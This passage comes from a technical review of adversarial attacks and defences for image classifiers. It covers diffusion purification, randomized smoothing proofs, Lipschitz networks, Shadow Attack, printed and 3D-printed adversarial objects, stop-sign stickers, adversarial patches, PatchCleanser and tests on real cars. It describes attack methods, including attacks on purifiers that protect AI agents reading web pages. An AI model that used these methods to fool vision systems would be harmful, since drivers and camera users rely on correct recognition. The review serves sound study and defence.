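The same heavy computation makes purification impractical for many uses. On a V100, an older data-centre chip, DiffPure took 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a t* of 0.1, 190 times as long as the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.1 seconds with a t* of 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per ImageNet image on the much faster H100. At that rate, one chip would need 48 days to clean a million images. Lee and Kim's eight-stage purifier took 47 seconds per image. Their accuracy figures came from combining ten runs, which would take nearly eight minutes per image if the chip ran them one after another.

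Nguyen and colleagues' own purifier, NADD, takes only 1.1 seconds because it uses a newer type of diffusion model with 29 steps. It adds more noise than DiffPure, both before and during denoising, and corrects the image along the way to keep the result within a ring around the input. The ring's outer edge preserves the content, while its inner edge keeps the result from being so close to an adversarial input that it falls in the same wrong class.

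NADD kept 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, two percentage points more than Lee and Kim's purifier. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L on RobustBench keeps 60.1% under the same attack and perturbation limit. NADD's shorter process makes it practical to compute full gradients, which helps with testing. But AutoAttack was the weaker attack in Lee and Kim's experiments on DiffPure, so the 44.2% may be too high.

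Tests of other recent purifiers have been uneven. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that projected gradient descent with averaging is more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with results for adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier was substantially more robust than standard ones against the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10. Low-frequency images made to fool that version of DiffPure also transferred poorly to TARO. Both of these tests reuse an attack designed for earlier purifiers, as Lee and Kim's test of their own purifier did.

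Computing exact gradients has become easier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides a general method for purifiers that work in many random steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used exact gradients to attack two purifiers that clean images of web pages for AI agents, then checked whether the attack had run for long enough. Continuing from the original stopping point to 180 steps, with one restart, lowered accuracy by another 15 percentage points for one purifier and 2.5 points for the other.

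A second check raised the L∞ budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page plain grey. The two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. The check covered only ten pages, and an agent can sometimes choose correctly by chance. But an attack with a budget that large should almost always succeed, so even this careful test probably overstated how robust the purifiers were.

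## Randomized smoothing and its guarantees

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far are upper bounds, but randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved that this method resists small perturbations. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then worked out the largest perturbation that such a proof can cover.

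### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier. The noise η adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big]$$

Suppose f gives the commonest label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance R of x, where:

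$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9 and about −1.28 at p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change a single value by 163 steps out of 255. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image equally can move each by only about 0.4 steps, far below the usual L∞ budget of 4/255.

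The theorem holds regardless of how f works or how the attacker searches. To see why, consider two classes and an attacker who adds a perturbation δ. This moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ without changing the cloud's shape. If δ is short compared with σ, the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily.

The defender knows that f labels 90% of the first cloud "cat", but not where the other 10% lies. In the worst case, it lies exactly where the shift adds the most probability. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share of copies labelled "cat" falls to:

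$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Φ turns a value back into a probability. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to half. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share under the same perturbation, so "cat" wins the vote for every perturbation shorter than 0.64.

The flat-boundary classifier also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A real network may withstand larger perturbations, but proving it would take more information about the network.

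The theorem also covers EOT, the attack that defeated random resizing and padding by averaging over their random choices, because the theorem limits how quickly such an average can change with the input.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the commonest label as the candidate.
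2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The last step treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability 1 − p_A, which can only make the radius smaller.

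If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the full 0.64. If 90 out of 100 do, the bound is only 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ, because rare disagreements could still be missing from the sample. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise.

Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image for a vote of 100, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a wrong label within the radius but not an abstention, so an attacker can make the system abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. The correct label still has a slight majority, as the theorem guarantees, but the sample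 is too small to confirm it.

### A denoiser as a filter with a guarantee

A σ of 0.5 is 128 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and ordinary classifiers do badly on images with that much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoising network in front of an unmodified classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be the denoiser and the classifier together.

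This denoiser's task is easier than that of the filters in the 2018 re-test because it only has to remove the bell-curve noise that the defender has just added, not find or remove the attacker's perturbation. If it works badly, the copies' predicted labels vary more, which lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but the certificate stays valid. DiffPure's design relies on the cleaned image being natural, whereas the proof for smoothing relies only on counting votes.

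Without a denoiser, a standard ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it labelled 4% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The denoiser raised this to 33%. Salman and colleagues trained it to preserve the classifier's labels as well as the pixels, which required gradients from the classifier. When they used gradients from other classifiers instead, certified accuracy was still 31%. They could therefore also protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to their internals.

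Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Such a model already knows how to remove noise of many strengths, so they only had to find the time step t whose noise matches σ:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

Here α_t has the same meaning as in DiffPure, and σ is on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. They ran the model once and used its estimate of the clean image, instead of removing the noise in many small steps. A single pass is much faster and gives an image that is blurrier but more faithful to the original. However, many steps did better than one with a newer sampler that adds no fresh noise. At a σ of 1.0, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 53.8% of the images denoised in many steps, compared with 35.8% of those denoised in one.

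The denoiser's single guess at the clean image still contains errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised image equals the clean one plus σ times the model's error in predicting the noise. Stronger noise therefore makes the denoised images differ more from the pictures the classifier was trained on. They looked for noise that produced the most confusing denoised images and trained the classifier on those images, as adversarial training does with perturbations.

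### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at increasing L2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
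| Hedayatnia and colleagues, classifier trained on denoising errors | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The rows overstate how well all four methods would work in practice, because each figure comes from the noise level that did best at that radius, and a real system has to choose one level. With a σ of 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0, because using 10,000 noisy copies per image limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8. With a σ of 1.0, they could certify 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, but accuracy on clean images was only 60%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier without noise.

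Some of the gain since 2019 comes from better classifiers trained on more data. To check this, Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then tuned on denoised images. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.8%, slightly higher than the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. The diffusion model therefore helps even without a larger training set.

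The 2025 figures are less certain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error alone could move a result by four or five points. Their closest baseline, the diffusion denoiser with a classifier tuned on ordinary denoised images, had a certified accuracy of 68% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 3.0. The improvement at every radius is encouraging, but a test on a thousand images would be much more convincing.

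On CIFAR-10, the best version that Carlini and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 79.3% at an L2 radius of 0.25. The adversarially trained network in the 2019 experiment on non-robust features had an accuracy of 82.5% at the same distance, but only against the attacks its designers had tried. At small L2 distances, certified accuracy is now only slightly lower than accuracy measured against specific attacks.

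### Proofs without sampling

Some methods bound a network's outputs directly. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take within an L∞ budget, then calculates the possible range of every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the logits. For example, if one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the correct class's lead is positive over its whole range, no attack within the budget can change the predicted label.

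The ranges tend to be too wide because the method treats them as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. If a network subtracts the first pixel from itself, the result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up across layers, so the defender usually has to train the network to keep the ranges narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the time and memory required make such methods impractical for complex networks.

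Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change. If a two-class score f(x) can change by at most K times the L2 distance between two images, the sign of the score cannot change within:

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

The simplest way to find K is to multiply the limits of all the layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, K is 1,024, even if no perturbation is doubled ten times in a row. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by building layers from matrices that rotate or reflect their input, which preserves distances, and from other operations that never increase them.

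The largest Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues, with about two billion parameters, had a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%. Smoothing does far better at that radius. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, whereas Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% with smoothing at the larger radius of 0.5.

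Lipschitz networks need only one pass per certificate, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) presents as a main attraction. Hu and colleagues also argue that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. But that chance is easy to reduce. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. The computation required for sampling is a better reason to prefer a Lipschitz network.

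Certificates that don't rely on sampling can also be wrong if the software has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier mistakenly approved any output whose scores were all equal. An attacker who could read the model could search for an input that produced such an output and get it certified at any radius. In response, they wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct.

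*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) looked for similar failures by planting special examples in the training data of two classifiers, one smoothed and one trained with CROWN-IBP, an interval-based method. Its attacks never succeeded within a positive certified radius. The planted examples had much smaller radii than regular examples, averaging 0.061 versus 0.449 under smoothing, but robust accuracy over the whole test set barely changed.

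### Stable labels that are wrong

A certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same label, which may be the wrong one. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and outputs the same label with probability 0.75. Every image then gets a certificate, although most of the labels are wrong. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in research because it counts only images that the classifier labels correctly, but the correct labels are not available when a system is in use.

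If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the original lies within that distance, the original must have the same label, so the attack did not change the label. The certificate cannot rule out a longer perturbation, but Cullen and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it provides no information about whether someone has attacked the image.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used longer perturbations to obtain certificates for wrong labels. Its Shadow Attack searches for a perturbation that gives most noisy copies of the image the same wrong label. The attack does not limit the perturbation's L2 length, but it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall changes in colour, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting perturbation resembles soft shadows. In one example,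 a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius.

The attack succeeded on every image where the classifier had not abstained. The table shows the average certified radius for natural images and for attacked ones.

| Images | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
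| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted images with a large radius would have trusted the attacked ones more. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their ImageNet results at the two higher noise levels show the reverse. A small radius might therefore help reveal an attack on ImageNet, but the attackers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

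These certificates are all correct, because the perturbations were larger in L2 norm than the certified radius. The attack shows that a change can exceed an L2 limit without people noticing it, as the low-frequency attack on DiffPure also showed later. A defender who needs protection against smooth changes in shading would need a guarantee that covers them.

Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.64 can skip all smaller perturbations. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) used this information to find the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median perturbation more than 10% smaller. The paper therefore advises giving certificates only to trusted users. Withholding certificates helps against outsiders, but anyone who has the model can calculate the radius.

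### Large L∞ budgets

An L∞ perturbation that changes every value in a 224-pixel-square ImageNet image by 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, certifying that distance would require a σ of at least 1.6, more than one and a half times the range from black to white. No smoothing-based defense therefore matches adversarial training at 4/255, where adversarial training keeps about 60% accuracy against known attacks.

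Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that if noise can certify an L∞ radius of ε for every classifier, its variance for nearly every pixel value must grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. The standard deviation therefore grows with √d · ε, so they expect the noise to eventually obscure the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise found that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice as d grows.

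Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. A larger picture of the same scene can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise partly averages out. Doubling the width and height roughly doubles the tolerable σ, and hence the L2 radius. It also doubles √d, so higher resolution alone leaves the L∞ radius about the same, still short of 4/255.

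The same arithmetic explains why the successful attacks on DiffPure don't contradict the smoothing guarantee. DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise, so the theorem also applies to a majority vote over its outputs. On CIFAR-10 its noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17, which limits the certified L2 radius to roughly 0.6 with 100,000 votes. The L∞ attacks could use perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, which is outside that radius.

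Some researchers have tried to reduce d instead. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds noise in a lower-dimensional space that leaves out directions that matter little in normal images but can be exploited by attackers. This resembles the 2017 defence that kept only the first principal components, but it comes with a proof. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from the claim that even the L2 radius shrinks as d grows. It bases this claim on an upper limit that contains the factor 5/√d. For Gaussian noise, though, the limit's other factor grows at about the same rate as √d, so the limit stays near 5σ. The case for reducing d is stronger for L∞ than for L2.

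### The cost of a certificate

*RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, at 110 seconds per image. Certification is still slow with better denoisers. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 copies of a single image took about two minutes. A defender with many processors can work on the copies at the same time because they are independent, but the total computation stays the same. Researchers therefore often certify only a few hundred images.

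A defender can certify a sample of images in advance, then classify images in normal operation by voting over fewer noisy copies of each. The sample shows how often the system is provably robust on similar images, but not whether it is robust on a particular new image.

*RRISE* tries to learn certificates in advance, so that a new image no longer needs thousands of passes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that need only a single pass and allows a set rate of false ones. Its guarantee holds on average over images, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure limits the chance of error for each image separately. The difference matters when an attacker chooses the image, because a proxy that is wrong for one ordinary image in a hundred could be wrong every time for images selected to mislead it.

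## Patches, printed objects and masking defences

The attacks described so far alter an image file directly. Many classifiers get their images from a camera instead, so an attacker can change only what the camera sees. Printing, lighting, distance and viewing angle all alter the pixels that reach the network, and these changes remove many perturbations that weren't designed to survive them, even without a filter. But attackers who allow for these changes have made printed signs and solid objects that fool networks from most viewpoints.

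### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They then classified the photographs with Inception v3, the network they had attacked. The attacks did not account for the camera. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that got their correct label back after printing and photography. Each figure starts from 102 randomly chosen images.

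| Largest change, out of 255 | Single gradient-sign step | Repeated steps | Repeated steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images did most to weaken the attack that was most effective on the files. With changes of up to 16, repeated steps towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photographs. The cruder single-step method reduced accuracy to about 36% on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

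They also tested images that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence before printing. For these images, the destruction rate for the least-likely-class attack rose from 72.2% to 87.5%, even though high confidence had helped attackers get past feature squeezing. The high confidence apparently depended on fine adjustments that the camera did not preserve.

These attacks were static, and the camera acted as the filter. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an adaptive attack that accounts for printing and photography, using a technique closely related to BPDA. In tests with 113 printouts and changes of 2 to 16 steps, printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, but the adapted ones often reduced accuracy to zero.

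### Does a moving viewpoint remove the threat?

A car sees a road sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this largely removes the danger. A perturbation might fool the network at one distance, but the car would read the sign correctly in most other frames, so a majority vote would be right.

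Researchers attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. From the shorter distance to the longer one, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the attack with repeated steps and from 51% to 93% for the L-BFGS attack. They also drove a car with a windscreen camera towards larger printed signs. The network mislabelled one perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest.

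The distance results are weaker than they look, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 metres. Distance also made one attack more effective. When Lu and colleagues used the single-step method against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, probably because that perturbation was coarser and showed up better from farther away. Lu and colleagues had not designed any of their attacks to work from several viewpoints, and they left open whether such an attack was possible.

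*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was. The paper introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) and used it to find one surface pattern that works, on average, over random variations in viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and printer colour error. For a fixed pose, each pixel in a computer-rendered view of an object is a weighted sum of pixels in its surface pattern, plus a constant, so an attacker can calculate how to change the pattern to affect the view.

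"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes two objects made with a colour 3D printer, a turtle designed so that Inception v3 would classify it as a rifle and a baseball designed so that it would be classified as an espresso. The researchers photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
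| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. A majority vote over the photographs of the altered prints would return "rifle" and "espresso", so voting over viewpoints can help the attacker. Two objects are a small sample, but in simulation 200 combinations of object and target label got the chosen wrong label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average. A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. The attackers knew the classifier's parameters.

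### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. They optimised the stickers over real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and over artificial variations. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

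In a stationary test, a road-sign classifier read a sign with stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, at up to 40 feet and 60 degrees. In video filmed from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, it gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Another sticker design, which spelled out words, succeeded in only 66.7% of the stationary positions.

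Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, on 17 types of sign, and they cut the sign out of each frame by hand. With less careful cropping, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label about 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. An object detector also has to locate the sign in the frame, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool such networks. Two months later, some of the researchers who had said there was no need to worry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which described a new attack using physical objects that fooled two standard object detectors, although it needed large perturbations.

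### Why a visible patch is a different problem

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They designed a single sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in any scene to produce a chosen label. If A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a rotation or change of size t, the best patch for target label ŷ is:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

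Because the average also covers different images, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This result comes from one scene, so it does not give a success rate. When Brown and colleagues tried the printed sticker on another company's phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

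"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may show several things, and so learns to pick the most prominent. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. People can see the patch, but many systems run without anyone checking the images, and a person who did notice it might mistake it for art.

Limits that keep a perturbation faint do not apply to patches. Changing a 32-by-32-pixel patch from black to white is a perturbation with an L2 length of about 55, far beyond the radii that randomized smoothing can certify. Colour rounding and other filters that remove faint detail are also poorly suited to removing a bold pattern designed to survive printing.

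A patch leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, which gives the defender one new advantage. A faint perturbation affects the same pixels as the object, so a filter has to separate the two. Masking a patch completely removes the attack and keeps most of the picture, but the defender does not know where the patch is.

### PatchCleanser

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this by trying masks all over the image. The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against, then a set of masks such that at least one of them will completely cover a patch of that size in any position. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start at most s pixels apart, each mask must be at least this wide:

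$$m = p + s - 1$$

For a 32×32-pixel patch on a 224×224-pixel image, about 2% of its area, a 6×6 grid of masks works with stride s = 33 and mask width m = 64. Along one row, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second starts at pixel 33. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so the first mask covers it, and the second mask covers a patch that starts at pixel 33.

The system then labels an image as follows:

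1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 results.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, note the commonest label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify the results.
4. If every second mask leaves that label unchanged, return it.
5. If no minority label passes this test, return the commonest label from step 1.

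Suppose a picture of a dog contains a patch that makes the classifier label it "cat". Of the 36 masked copies, 33 are labelled "cat", two are labelled "dog" because their masks cover the patch, and one is labelled "fox" because its mask covers only part of the patch. The system keeps the "fox" mask in place and adds the other masks one at a time. One of them covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the system rejects "fox". When the system starts with a "dog" mask instead, the patch is already covered, so the label stays "dog" with every second mask and the system returns "dog".

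To certify a clean test image, the defender applies every possible pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations. If the classifier gives the correct label for all of them, no patch of the assumed size can change the system's answer. The proof depends on a simple fact. If x is the clean image, x′ is the same image with a patch, and mask m covers the patch, then the two masked images are identical:

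$$x' \odot m = x \odot m$$

The symbol ⊙ means applying the mask. Any result whose masks include one that covers the patch therefore gets the correct label. This rules out each way in which the system could return a wrong label:

- A wrong label cannot win unanimously in step 2, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass step 4, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
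- A wrong label cannot win by default in step 5. In that case the mask that covers the patch gave a minority label, the correct one. Every second mask leaves it correct, so the system returns it in step 4.

The proof holds for any classifier and any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The table gives results on ImageNet with a vision transformer that was 84.8% accurate without the defence. The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

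| Patch the defender guards against | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The best method before PatchCleanser certified 26.0% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and had a clean accuracy of 54.6%. PatchCleanser lowers a classifier's clean accuracy by about one point, a far better trade-off than most defences against faint perturbations offer.

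The guarantee does not apply if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Certified accuracy falls as the assumed patch grows, to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image. The system took 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%, because each mask had to be larger and hid more of the object.

### Later masking defences

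The certificate depends on recognising partly covered objects, so training on images of them helps. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved certified accuracy this way without changing the masking procedure. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features, which avoids rerunning the earlier layers for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels.

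*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, with only one round of masking. The masks are arranged so that exactly six cover any possible patch, and the system returns a label that appears exactly six times. The paper's theorems show how to place the masks but do not prove that this voting rule is safe, so the 75.5% is not guaranteed. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, "dog", one more masked copy also gives "dog", and all the others give "cat". No label appears exactly six times, so the system falls back on the majority and answers "cat".

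PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its correct label. It can therefore give the share of test images that are safe, but it cannot show that a new image is safe if that image may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) presents a method that can certify patched images, but warns that such a method can certify a wrong label if the classifier would have mislabelled the clean image.

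How well masking works depends on the subject of the image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German road signs with a normally trained ResNet-50, and 1.7% with a smaller network. One mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. They retrained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, especially near the centre, and certified accuracy rose to 60.0% and 53.5% respectively.

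Those figures are for one square digital patch covering 2.4% of the image, not for the stop-sign attack, which used several stickers. Masking also can't do much about the turtle, because the pattern covers its whole surface and a mask that hid the pattern would hide the turtle too.

### Measurements on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system, using printed signs in real driving conditions. Later tests on several cars suggest that such successes are uncommon.

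Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two publicly available networks because they had no access to the cars' software. They tried each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, network, car and sign three times. Two combinations, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported when transferring the attacks between research models.

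Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten moments succeeds only 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to get a car to respond to a false sign, because one detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

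This is a stronger version of the viewpoint argument, but it applies only to hiding attacks. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the calculated success rate of some published hiding attacks fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the network. But those attacks had not been designed to beat the memory. Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the road, since two attacks fooled a car that had memory and none fooled the car without it.

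### Demonstrations in 2026

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the pattern was meant to stop the software from recognising the car, not to stop the camera from recording it. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern worked, and that other patterns from the project had defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. The article doesn't give a success rate for the Flock camera, the number of passes or a comparison with an unpatterned car, so the test does not show how often the pattern would work.

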